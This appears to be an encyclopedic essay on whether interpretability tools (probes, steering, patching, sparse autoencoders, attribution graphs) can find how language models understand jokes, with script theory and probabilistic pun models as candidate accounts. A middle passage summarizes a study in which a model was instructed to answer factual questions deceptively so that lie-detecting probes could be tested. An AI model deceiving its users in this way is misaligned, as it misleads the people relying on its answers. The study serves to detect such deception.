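# Humor Comprehension as a Test of What Interpretability Can Find in Language Models

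## The question, a sample joke and the tools of interpretability

In artificial intelligence (AI), humor comprehension is a program's ability to recognize, explain, write or judge jokes. Older programs followed rules written by people and could handle only narrow kinds of humor. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to handle many kinds of jokes while learning to predict text, without being given rules for jokes. Interpretability research examines the inside of these models to find out how they produce their output. Applied to humor, it can test whether scholars' theories of human jokes also predict what a model computes when it explains a joke. A related question is whether anyone has found that computation yet.

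The pun "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with battery" is a convenient test case. It comes from Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a demonstration project for a course from the lab of the computer scientist David Bau. In law, battery is the crime of striking or unlawfully touching someone, and "dangerous", "arrested" and "charged with" support that reading. A battery also powers a phone, and "iPhone" supports this electrical reading. "Charged" fits both, since prosecutors charge suspects and owners charge phones. Only the legal reading gives a grammatical sentence, although the event it describes, a phone's arrest, is absurd. Nobody says that a phone "was charged with battery", so the electrical reading rests on the association between "iPhone", "charged" and "battery".

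A joke's setup builds an expectation, and its punchline overturns it. Here the setup ends at "with" and the punchline is a single word. The joke is a same-spelling pun because that word has one spelling and two meanings. A sound-alike pun uses two words that sound similar, as in another of the project's jokes, about a crab who never shared his toys because he was "shellfish".

### Four tasks

People say that a model "gets" a joke when it does any of several quite different things. It may recognize the joke by telling it apart from an ordinary sentence. It may explain the joke by naming the two meanings of "battery" and the words that suggest each one. It may also write its own joke or rate how funny a joke is.

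Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. A program could recognize the iPhone joke as a joke merely because telephones do not get arrested, without detecting that "battery" has a second meaning. Explaining the joke requires that second meaning, but a model could repeat someone else's explanation from its training data. Writing such a joke requires a word with two suitable meanings and a setup that allows both. Rating a joke has no right answer apart from the taste of an audience.

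The pun project's builders used Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to expand a few seed puns into about 1,000 candidates. The models then acted as comedy critics, scoring each joke from 0 to 10 and explaining its double meaning. Claude revised the jokes that averaged below 7 with Gemini and Claude, and a round of hand editing left 205. Because the scores came from two models, they don't measure how funny people find the jokes.

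To test other models, Neural Mechanics cut each sentence off before its last word and collected each model's completions. "Battery" counts as a punny ending, while "assault" and "theft" count as straight ones. This test comes closest to the task of writing. It is reasonable over 205 jokes but weak on this joke alone, because battery is an ordinary criminal charge and a model could supply it without using the word "iPhone".

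### Hand-written rules and learned numbers

Symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, applies hand-written rules to explicit symbols. A symbolic program for the iPhone joke might contain dictionary entries with two senses each for "battery" and "charge", the facts that phones contain batteries and that courts try people for battery, and a rule for finding a word whose two senses both have support in the sentence. Programmers have to write each of these, but anyone can then read them.

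In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, use the chess program Deep Blue as their example of a legible program. Its engineers could explain what every number in it meant and predict roughly what would happen if they changed one. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a more recent example from 2026. This program has no neural network, and a person can read every step it takes. It solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

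A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of numbers that a training procedure adjusted repeatedly until the network predicted text well. Engineers wrote the procedure but not the numbers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander repeats the common phrase that models are "grown, not built". The model contains no entry for "battery", and a researcher can't simply look for the neuron that stands for batteries, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things and most concepts are spread over many neurons.

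### The tools, with the joke as input

Researchers have built tools for this situation. They hope to find a mechanism, meaning the internal parts of a model and the steps by which those parts produce a behavior. They want to show this by intervention, not only by correlation.

Nearly all the tools operate on the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each word position and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

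hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention step has made its addition. Attention mostly moves information between positions. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, mostly transforms what is already at one position. At "battery" the vector starts out as a representation of that word alone, and attention can then add material from "iPhone" and "arrested". Information travels only forward along the text, so the vector at "charged" cannot reflect the word "battery", which comes later. A model that connects the two must either keep both senses of "charged" available or recover the second one when "battery" arrives.

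A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off these vectors. Alexander explains the idea with a toy network of three neurons. If the average activation over many texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list defines a direction, and new activations that point the same way probably concern cats. For humor, a researcher would collect jokes and non-jokes, record the vector at the last word of each, and fit

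ŷ = g(Wh + b),

in which h is the vector, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a verdict such as "joke". To check that the probe is not just memorizing, the researcher trains another on randomly assigned labels. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it, and observes how the output changes. Neural Mechanics' *Week 0*, the course's opening lesson, describes an example from Todd and colleagues. They gave a model pairs of opposites such as "hot" and "cold", extracted a vector from its attention heads, and inserted that vector while the model processed "The word 'fast' means". The model answered "slow". In a similar experiment on the joke, a researcher would subtract the average activation on straight sentences from the average on puns, add the difference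 at "with", and check whether "battery" becomes more likely relative to "theft". Success would show that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the model normally uses it or that no other direction would work. Barez and colleagues give the same caution about directions that control whether a model refuses a request.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with" and again with "plumber" in place of "iPhone". In each case the researcher measures M, the model's preference for "battery" over "theft". The next step is to repeat the iPhone run while overwriting one internal part with its value from the plumber run. The effect of that part is

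M(original run) − M(patched run).

A large difference means that the part carries something from "iPhone" that favors "battery". The choice of comparison sentence limits what the method can find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prompts about the capitals of Italy and France. Patching between them locates what makes the model answer "Rome" rather than "Paris", but not what makes it answer with a city at all. Likewise, patching between the phone and plumber sentences cannot locate how the model processes "arrested", because both sentences contain that word.

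In ablation the researcher removes something and looks for what the model can no longer do. The thing removed may be a neuron, a whole component or a direction. To delete a direction w from a vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

*Week 0* describes an experiment on a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Bau and colleagues switched off each of 9,000 neurons in turn and found one whose removal turned off the lamps in many pictures, though no lamps were labeled in the training data. With the pun, one would delete a candidate "joke direction" and check whether the model can still explain the sentence. A failure is informative only if deleting a random direction of the same size does less harm. If the model can still explain the pun, the direction may still matter, since a second copy of the information elsewhere can preserve the behavior.

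Researchers mostly use the tools described so far to test ideas they already have. A sparse autoencoder can give them new ideas to test. It is a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a meaning one can name. At the word "battery", a researcher might hope to find one feature for criminal charges, another for phone parts and, with luck, a third for wordplay.

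Autoencoders have limits that temper this hope. Alexander recounts that a feature researchers had labeled "God" responded to many kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the real activations made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also note that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat transcripts had them. A missing joke feature might therefore mean only that the autoencoder was trained on too few jokes.

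An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced the next word for a single prompt. The best-known method, Circuit Tracer, first replaces the model's MLPs with an approximation built from sparse features. It then computes the strength of each connection from how active the earlier feature is and how strongly its output affects the later one through the network. A graph of the iPhone sentence could show features for phones and for criminal charges both feeding "battery", or only the legal ones. The first result would suggest that the model was processing the sentence as a pun, and the second that it was processing an ordinary police report. But the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. It can show that information from "iPhone" reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to it, which may be the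 more interesting part for a pun. The approximation also leaves things out, so a graph remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the features it names.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Probes take the least work of these tools, and their results are the easiest to overstate. Suppose a probe identifies jokes with 95% accuracy. This shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list the ways in which the inference from one to the other fails. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies jokes, such as objects that behave like people. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. And a sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in noise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many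 different probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions, so accuracy alone cannot identify a direction the model uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap directly. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, then took a probe for truth and falsehood in the model and broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted strongly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did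 change the probe's reading.

The effect was smaller in the checks, but the order of the three groups held every time. Across five repetitions with a fixed number of features, shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and probe-only features flipped 5.9%. The experiment covered only one layer of one fairly small model, and it concerned truth, not humor. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from positions that no longer affected the answer.

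A probe that activates on the iPhone sentence but not on the plumber sentence is a good starting point. To claim that the model uses the representation the probe found, a researcher has to alter that representation and see the model's explanation, punchline or rating change as well.

### Yudkowsky's market

Early uses of these methods located stored facts. In one well-known case, researchers found where a model called GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The question about humor comes from Yudkowsky's response to that result. He opened a market, which he also judges, on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money. Its text survives in a copy on the site Mantic, under a title that begins *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…* The rest of the title requires the pattern's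 meaning to be of a kind that AI and cognitive science did not know in 2006. Yudkowsky calls 2006 an arbitrary choice, made to fall before the rise of deep learning.

Most of the text describes what does not qualify. The Eiffel Tower result does not, because a GOFAI programmer could have written the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). GPT-J could also give directions from Berlin to the relocated tower, and how it did that remained unknown. Finding a map inside a model, with spatial coordinates for places, would not qualify either, however impressive the discovery, since video games stored locations that way long before 2006. Yudkowsky also excludes the statistical methods of the time, naming linear regression, principal component analysis (which finds the main directions of variation in data) and k-nearest-neighbor (which classifies a new case by the stored cases most like it). He also rules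 out temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction using the next one, and other algorithms that neuroscientists knew by then.

He writes that the excluded methods could not "invent new funny jokes", carry on a realistic conversation or do intellectual labor. He expects interpretability to keep finding the old-fashioned steps inside a model and to miss whatever makes the new abilities possible. The undated copy shows the market at 26%, so the bettors mostly agreed with him at that point.

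If Anyone Builds It gives some of the thinking behind this. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce examined a small model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Some of its most active internal units were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the units for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky recalls applauding, but he also thought that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program, and that it brought nobody closer to understanding how a model talks like a person.

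### Why jokes

Humor is a good test, partly because it is so open-ended. Understanding the iPhone joke requires some knowledge of criminal law and consumer electronics. Another joke in the same collection is about two antennas that met on a roof, and a wedding with "excellent reception". No short list of facts or rules covers both jokes, let alone others, so a mechanism that handled jokes in general would have to do more than look things up.

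There are also rival theories of what a joke consists of, some of them centuries old. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined precisely enough to label examples. The theories supply such concepts, and where they disagree, they give researchers different things to look for. But a concept from an old theory was familiar long before 2006, so finding it in a model could explain how models handle jokes and still fail Yudkowsky's criterion.

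The last practical advantage is that changing one word can remove the pun, which gives a researcher two nearly identical inputs to patch between. Replacing "battery" with "theft" does this, as does replacing "iPhone" with "plumber", which leaves the punchline intact. But the plumber version also removes the absurdity of the arrest, so a difference between the two runs could come from either the pun or the absurdity. "The dangerous teapot was arrested and charged with battery" keeps the absurdity and leaves out the phone.

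## The view that a joke fits one text to two opposed situations

In 1985, Victor Raskin published the theory of jokes that linguists have adopted most widely, according to *Humor in Language* (Attardo, 2017). Salvatore Attardo helped to extend the theory, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The theory's basic unit is the script, a bundle of stored knowledge about a kind of situation, such as a visit to a doctor. Anyone who has this script knows that patients have symptoms, that they want to see the doctor and that the doctor may be out.

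Raskin (1985), in *Semantic Theory of Humor*, gives two conditions that together make a text a joke. The text has to be compatible, "fully or in part, with two different scripts", and the two scripts have to be opposite in a special sense. Raskin hoped that every verbal joke, and no other text, would meet both conditions, though in practice his aim was limited to jokes with a punchline.

"Opposite" has a special, broad sense in this view. Krikmann's (2006) survey, *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, lists three forms: an actual situation against a non-existent one, an expected state of affairs against an abnormal one, and a possible situation against an impossible one. Some script pairs are ordinary opposites, such as good and bad, but most are local antonyms, which are opposites only within the particular text.

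### A patient, a doctor's wife and an iPhone

In Raskin's favorite example, a patient with a bronchial whisper asks at the door whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in.

Up to the wife's last words, everything fits the script for visiting a doctor. The patient is ill, the illness explains the whisper, and it is natural to ask whether the doctor is home. The wife's invitation breaks this script, because a patient has no reason to go in when the doctor is out. The reader looks for another script and finds the one for visiting a lover. In that script, the husband's absence is a reason to go in, and people whisper to keep the visit secret. The two scripts overlap on the whispering, which fits both. The lover script also explains why the joke mentions the wife's looks, which are irrelevant to a medical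 visit.

Raskin also analyzed the joke from the bottom up, much as a program would. He started from the dictionary senses of each word, used combination rules to select senses that fit together, and paraphrased each sentence along with what it implied. This led him to ask why the wife wants the patient to come in. From the rules alone, he could answer only that she had not understood that the patient came to see the doctor. To reach the lover interpretation, he needed what he called world information, general knowledge beyond the meanings of the words.

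The iPhone joke meets the first condition only because Raskin allows a script to fit "in part". The script for prosecuting a criminal fits everything except the phone, while the script for using a phone does not account for "arrested" or "with". The two overlap on "charged" and "battery". The best candidate for the opposition between them is possible versus impossible, since a court cannot prosecute a phone but people can charge one with electricity.

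Raskin names contradiction and ambiguity as the two main triggers that move a reader from one script to another. In the doctor joke, the wife's invitation contradicts the medical script, and the reader has to give that script up to make sense of the invitation. In the pun, the word "battery" is only ambiguous, so the reader adds the phone's battery without giving up the criminal meaning. "Switching" scripts therefore describes the doctor joke better than the pun.

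Opposition is harder to find in other puns. *Machine humour*, a doctoral thesis on computer-made riddles (Binsted, 1996), gives the example of a riddle that asks for a cross between a sheep and a kangaroo. The answer is "a woolly jumper", where "jumper" means both a sweater, in British English, and an animal that jumps. Binsted can't see what is opposite about these two senses, and concludes that "script opposition" is scarcely more specific than "incongruity". Looking for oppositions inside a model raises the same difficulty, since a probe for them would need a rule for deciding when two scripts are opposites.

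### Six resources and their order

In 1991 Attardo and Raskin expanded the theory into the General Theory of Verbal Humor. They started with a light-bulb joke in which it takes five Poles to change a bulb, one to hold the bulb and four to turn the table he is standing on. By varying one aspect of the joke at a time, they identified six "knowledge resources" that together determine its text. They ranked the resources so that a choice in one limits the choices in those below it.

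| Resource, highest first | What it fixes | Light-bulb joke | iPhone joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | The two opposed scripts | Clever and stupid ways to do a simple job | Running a phone and prosecuting a criminal |
| Logical mechanism | The playful logic that joins them | The room turns while the bulb stays still | One word has a meaning in each script |
| Situation | Objects, places, activities | Changing a bulb | An arrest |
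| Target | The butt of the joke, if any | Poles | None |
| Narrative strategy | The form of the text | Question and answer | One-sentence report |
| Language | The exact wording | This phrasing | This phrasing |

The logical mechanism is the most important resource and the least well defined. Attardo and Raskin changed it in the light-bulb joke by having the four helpers look for the right screwdriver, which replaces the reversal of bulb and room with a false analogy between bulbs and screws. The logic only has to persuade a listener who is willing to go along with a joke, so it needn't be valid. But Binsted points out that Attardo and Raskin gave no criteria for telling which mechanism a joke uses, even though this resource seems to contain the essential knowledge of how to combine two incongruous ideas in a funny way.

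If the ranking is right, two jokes that differ only in language should seem almost the same, and two that differ in script opposition should seem least alike, with the other resources spaced evenly between them. In 1993 the psychologist Willibald Ruch, working with Attardo and Raskin, tested this prediction on 534 people. They used light-bulb jokes, blonde jokes and jokes about the chicken that crossed the road. Each set had seven texts, built to differ in a single resource. The participants rated the similarity of pairs on a five-point scale.

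The ratings matched the lower half of the theory's ranking. Changes of language made the least difference, followed by changes of narrative strategy and then changes of target. In the upper half, the theory ranks situation lowest, then logical mechanism, then script opposition, but in the ratings a new logical mechanism made less difference than a new situation or a new script opposition. The latter two did not differ significantly from each other. In a follow-up, Howard, Maronna and Beirne (2024) describe the 1993 pattern as matching the theory "largely but not completely".

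Ruch and colleagues offered three explanations. The ranking could be wrong, other factors could have affected how people perceived the poorly understood logical mechanism, or the mechanism could be an artefact of the theory, in which case it should be dropped. Krikmann offers a simpler explanation, that people were judging whether two texts were versions of the same joke. They would count a paraphrase as the same joke, but not a story about something else. This would produce much of the observed pattern without any ranking of six resources, and would explain why the situation mattered so much. The 1993 results therefore support the distinction between wording and content better than they support the order within the content.

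### JAPE and the cereal killer

Scripts, rules and oppositions look like the parts of a symbolic program, and Attardo and Raskin wrote one called LIBJOG. For each mocked group, it stored a set of numbers and activities, which it pasted into a fixed sentence about light bulbs. They built it mainly to show how poorly such cut-and-paste methods work, since the joke was already in the stored entry.

JAPE was a more serious attempt. *An implemented model of punning riddles* (Binsted and Ritchie, 1994) first described it, and Binsted's thesis presents a larger version, JAPE-2. JAPE's dictionary contains only general information about words and nothing specific to jokes. The program builds the riddle "What do you call a murderer with fibre? A cereal killer" in four steps.

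1. In the lexicon it finds that a serial killer is a kind of murderer and that cereal has fibre. A list of words that sound alike pairs "serial" with "cereal".
2. It applies a schema, a set of conditions on words. This one calls for a familiar two-word phrase whose first word sounds like some other word. "Serial killer" qualifies, and swapping the first word gives "cereal killer".
3. It invents a meaning for the new phrase by taking one fact from each source: something that is a murderer and has fibre.
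4. A template, a sentence with gaps, turns the phrase and its meaning into a question and an answer.

Only the schema is specific to humor. Given an ordinary phrase, the other parts would produce an ordinary question, such as "What do you call a person who douses flames?" Binsted wrote thirteen schemata, including ones for spoonerisms ("a cute mitten" and "a mute kitten") and for single phrases with two senses.

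In the 1994 trial, 14 judges scored 188 riddles from 0 to 5. The average was 1.5, which Binsted and Ritchie summed up as "jokes, but pathetic ones". Binsted tested JAPE-2 on 122 children at a science festival in Edinburgh, most of them between eight and eleven, an age at which children enjoy such riddles. Each child heard about twenty texts from a pool of 100 riddles by JAPE, 60 from published joke books and 40 questions and answers that were not jokes. The child said whether each text was a joke and how funny it was.

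On average, 60% of the children who heard a JAPE riddle called it a joke, compared with 81% for the published riddles and a little over 20% for the non-jokes. Among the texts the children called jokes, JAPE's averaged 3.14 out of 5 for funniness and the published ones 3.57. Both gaps were statistically significant. When Binsted kept only the 20 riddles whose words were the most familiar, concrete and easy to picture, 72% of children called them jokes, and the difference from the published riddles was no longer significant. But with so few riddles, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

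JAPE therefore produced recognizable jokes from hand-written rules, which is more than symbolic AI often gets credit for, but it is weaker evidence for script theory. Binsted notes that the program fits the General Theory, with the schema serving as the logical mechanism and the template as the language. But JAPE does not represent script opposition, which Attardo and Raskin consider essential to any joke. Binsted suggests that either opposition matters little in punning riddles or every riddle of this kind has the same opposition built in. Binsted adds that the theory is so general that many different programs would fit it, so one program's success does little to confirm it.

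JAPE also only wrote jokes, a task Binsted chose because making a pun takes much less knowledge of the world than understanding one. Programs for understanding puns were even narrower. One by Takizawa could find the two similar-sounding words behind some Japanese puns. Ephratt proposed that a program could parse a joke by choosing the least likely reading at its most ambiguous point. Ephratt's example, which Binsted admits to not getting, is a joke about a gold-miner who "has strong hands and boxes", where the unlikely reading is that the miner boxes.

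### Missing knowledge or a missing process

When JAPE's riddles failed, its dictionary was often the cause. WordNet, the large word database that JAPE-2 used, lists "running away" as a kind of feat, which led to the riddle "What do you call a clever feat? Cunning away." The database also lacked many useful links, such as one from bombs to exploding, and had none of the stereotypes that many jokes depend on. Binsted concludes that a better store of knowledge would improve the program more than anything else.

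This evidence supports the strongest claim script theorists can make, which is that such programs lacked knowledge of the world, not a new kind of process. Raskin's analysis of the doctor joke stopped where his rules lacked the knowledge needed to continue. A system that knew about marriage, adultery and whispering could finish the analysis using the procedure he had already described, which was to notice that the first script fails, find another that fits, and check that the two are opposites. A language model has learned a great deal about marriage and adultery from its training text. If the claim is right, it might understand jokes by the same procedure, with much more knowledge to search.

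Krikmann doubts that the procedure would work even then. Raskin sketched a way to search for the second script but gave no semantic criterion for recognizing a good match, and Krikmann compares the sketch to the notorious instructions for fitting four elephants into a Mini. A larger store would make the search harder because it adds wrong scripts along with the right one. JAPE had this problem on a small scale. WordNet lists a pessimistic investor as one sense of "bear", and JAPE-2 had no way to tell which sense belongs in "grizzly bear", so it could produce the riddle "What do you call a gruesome investor? A grisly bear." Binsted counts this as a gap in the data. But a person who knows the financial sense ignores it without effort when the subject is grizzlies, and nobody had written down how people do this. JAPE's failures show that knowledge was missing, but they don't show whether a way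 of selecting the relevant knowledge was missing too.

### What a researcher could look for in a model

If a language model handles the iPhone joke as script theory describes, then after processing "battery" it should have one representation of prosecuting a criminal and another of running a phone. A researcher could train a probe for each on ordinary text, such as police reports and phone manuals, so that neither probe learns anything about jokes. Both probes should respond to the iPhone sentence, but only the prosecution probe should respond when the phone is replaced with a plumber. If the two representations are separate, deleting one should leave the other readable by its probe.

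This prediction depends on a script having a compact representation somewhere in the network, which Raskin never assumed. A model could instead keep its knowledge of arrests in many places and never combine it into one unit. It is also unclear from Raskin's usage what would count as a script. Krikmann complains that in the later chapters of Raskin's book one could replace "script" with "theme" or "motif" without losing anything.

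Attardo's later work suggests where in the sentence to look. It distinguishes the connector, which fits both readings, from the disjunctor, which forces the reader to switch from one to the other. In the Italian and American jokes that Attardo and colleagues examined, the disjunctor usually came at the end, and in jokes that depend on wording it usually followed the connector. In the iPhone joke, "charged" is an early connector, and "battery" is both a connector and the disjunctor. A model reading from left to right could therefore represent one script at "charged" and both only at "battery".

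Ablation allows a stronger test, because removing either script should destroy the joke and leave the other reading. The doctor joke suits this test best. Without the lover script, a model should still follow the medical story and explain the invitation as the wife's misunderstanding, which is the explanation Raskin's rules produced. Without the medical script, it should describe a secret visit without identifying a joke. The iPhone joke is less symmetrical, since removing the phone script leaves an absurd arrest for violence, while removing the prosecution script leaves no complete reading. Both tests assume that the model relies on the representation the researcher removed and can't rebuild the script from the words when asked for an explanation.

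A text can involve two scripts without being a joke. "The officer charged her phone before prosecutors charged the suspect with theft" should activate both probes, but it isn't funny. Each script in this sentence has its own words, whereas the scripts in the joke share the word "battery" and conflict. So a model that works as Raskin describes would also need to represent the overlap and the opposition. The theory defines this part least exactly, and JAPE left it out.

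The General Theory adds a prediction about similarity. Let a and b be the vectors that a model forms for two jokes. A common measure of how alike they are is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Using sets of jokes like those of 1993, a researcher could check whether the measure is highest for pairs that differ only in language and falls step by step to pairs that differ in script opposition. A harder test would compare three texts: the iPhone joke, the same sentence with "theft" for "battery", and the joke about the antennas whose wedding had an excellent reception. The theft sentence shares nearly all its wording with the iPhone joke but has no pun. The antenna joke shares almost none of the wording, but it too treats machines as people and turns on a word with two meanings. At some layer the two jokes should be closer to each other than either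 is to the theft sentence.

This requires the researcher to assume that distances between activations reflect what kind of joke a text is. They might mostly reflect its topic, and if models resemble the raters of 1993, the situation could outweigh everything else. Puns are a further complication because a small change of wording can also change how the joke works. In the iPhone joke, replacing "battery" with "assault" changes the wording, which is the lowest-ranked resource, but it also removes the logical mechanism, which is the second highest. A fair test would have to compare puns with puns on the same topic.

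### A theory of texts

Each of these predictions needed an added assumption because Raskin's conditions describe finished texts, not how they are processed. That limitation is the main objection to using the theory to study models. One model might build both scripts as soon as it reached the punchline, while another might work out the second script only when asked to explain the joke. Both could explain the joke perfectly, and it would satisfy Raskin's conditions either way. If an experiment found no trace of two scripts at "battery", a defender of the theory could drop the assumption about timing and keep the theory.

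Attardo and Raskin agree with the description but deny that it is a fault. Krikmann reports that they stress that the General Theory is an analytical construct and does not model how people produce jokes in real time. The background to Raskin's book is Noam Chomsky's linguistics, in which a grammar defines the sentences of a language without describing how speakers construct them. Raskin, Hempelmann and Taylor, in *How to Understand and Assess a Theory*, likewise present the theory and its later versions as linguistic semantics, the study of what texts mean.

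On those terms, no discovery inside a model could refute or support the theory, but its proponents have not always kept to them. Their 1991 summary describes a punchline that makes the hearer backtrack and notice another interpretation, which is a claim about what happens in a mind. The 1993 experiment tested whether ordinary people perceive the ranking of resources. If that test was fair, so is a similar test on models.

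Developers in 2026 also list the theory's resources in prompts for models that write jokes, and use them to label collections of jokes. Neither use tests the theory, because a model can name a script opposition on request without using one when it writes jokes unprompted, and people who label the jokes already assume the categories that a test would have to examine.

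## The view that a joke is a pattern of probabilities

Script theorists never found an exact rule for deciding when two scripts are opposed. Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013) avoided this problem in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity* by replacing opposition with two quantities that a computer can calculate. One is how evenly a sentence supports its two meanings, and the other is how much the words supporting one meaning differ from those supporting the other. They wanted to measure incongruity, the clash between what a setup leads a listener to expect and what the punchline says.

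### Inferring a meaning and the words it explains

Kao and colleagues' main example is "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." The sentence can mean that the magician pulled a rabbit out of a hat or that he tore at his hair. Since the written word is "hare", it isn't obvious why a reader would think of hair. Kao and colleagues explain this with a noisy-channel model, in which readers allow for misprints and misheard words, so they consider both "hare" and "hair" and weigh each against the rest of the sentence.

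The model ignores word order and treats the sentence as a collection w of content words that came from a hidden topic m, here either "hare" or "hair". Each word has one of two origins. It may reflect the topic, in which case its probability is P(wᵢ|m), or it may be noise, in which case its probability is just its general frequency, P(wᵢ). An indicator fᵢ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The reader sees only the words and has to infer the rest:

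P(m, f | w) = P(m | w) · P(f | m, w).

The first factor is the probability of each meaning. The second concerns which words that meaning explains, or puts "in focus". If the topic is "hare", it explains "magician", and if the topic is "hair", it explains "pulled". To get the first factor, the model adds up every possible division of the words into topic and noise:

P(m | w) ∝ Σ_f P(m) P(f) Πᵢ P(wᵢ | m, fᵢ).

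Kao and colleagues estimated P(m) from word counts on the web and assumed that every division was equally likely beforehand. To estimate P(wᵢ|m), they asked 200 volunteers to rate the relatedness of 1,460 word pairs and converted the ratings into probabilities.

Ambiguity is the entropy of the distribution over meanings, a standard measure of uncertainty:

Amb = −Σₖ P(mₖ | w) log P(mₖ | w).

It is highest when the two meanings are equally likely. Distinctiveness compares the distribution over focus sets under one meaning, F₁ = P(f | m₁, w), with the distribution under the other, F₂:

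Dist = Σ_f [F₁(f) log (F₁(f)/F₂(f)) + F₂(f) log (F₂(f)/F₁(f))].

The two terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction, which measure how poorly one distribution approximates another. A joke needs both quantities. "I went to the bank" is ambiguous but not funny, because none of its words support either the river or the money meaning.

### The iPhone joke in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model was built for sound-alike pairs, but it also applies to the iPhone joke if the two topics are the two meanings of "battery", the crime and the power cell. Suppose that, before reading the sentence, a reader gives the crime a probability of 0.45 and the power cell 0.55. Each ratio in the table is the word's frequency in texts on that topic divided by its frequency in general. A word with ratio ρ is in focus with probability ρ/(1 + ρ).

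| Word | Ratio, crime | Ratio, power cell | In focus if crime | In focus if power cell | Adds to distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrested | 4 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 bits |
| iPhone | 1/4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 bits |
| charged | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| plumber | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each word multiplies a meaning's probability by 1 + ρ. For the crime, "arrested", "iPhone" and "charged" give 5 × 1.25 × 5, and for the power cell they give 1.25 × 5 × 5. The products are equal, so the probabilities of the two meanings stay at 0.45 and 0.55. The ambiguity is 0.99 bits, just under the maximum of 1. In a plain sentence such as "The sailor was convicted of assault and battery", the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 0.29 bits.

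The divergence for "arrested" is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8), or 1.2 bits, in each direction, for a total of 2.4 bits. "iPhone" adds another 2.4, and "charged" adds nothing because it fits both meanings equally well, so the joke's distinctiveness score is 4.8 bits.

Replacing "iPhone" with "plumber" halves the distinctiveness to 2.4 bits. It also shifts the probabilities of the two meanings to about 0.77 and 0.23, but the ambiguity only falls to 0.78 bits. So changing one word ruins the pun and reduces distinctiveness much more than ambiguity.

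The example also shows a weakness in the model, which rates the power-cell meaning as slightly more likely even though "charged with battery" only makes sense as a criminal charge. Kao and colleagues report the same kind of failure with "The actors had one great movie after another. They were on a role." People found it funny, but it scored low on their measures because the second meaning depends on the idiom "on a roll" and the model doesn't account for idioms.

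### Which measure predicts what

The 2013 experiment used 235 sentences. There were 65 puns, 40 copies of puns with one word changed to remove the joke, and 130 ordinary sentences containing the same ambiguous words. A hundred people rated how funny they were. The best-fitting formula was

funniness = −0.699 + 1.338 × ambiguity + 0.183 × distinctiveness.

Both coefficients were statistically significant, but together the measures explained only 14.5% of the variation in the ratings. That figure is slightly inflated, because Kao and colleagues chose two free constants in the model to maximize it on the same sentences.

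The formula leaves out much of what makes individual sentences funny. Replacing the magician with a professor hardly changes the ambiguity (0.575 against 0.570, in natural logarithms) but lowers distinctiveness from 3.405 to 2.698. The formula correctly predicts that the magician sentence is funnier, but only by about 0.12 points, while the actual gap was 1.39. In another pair, a cake "in tiers" at an emotional wedding was far funnier than a mother-in-law "in tiers", although the mother-in-law sentence had the highest possible ambiguity.

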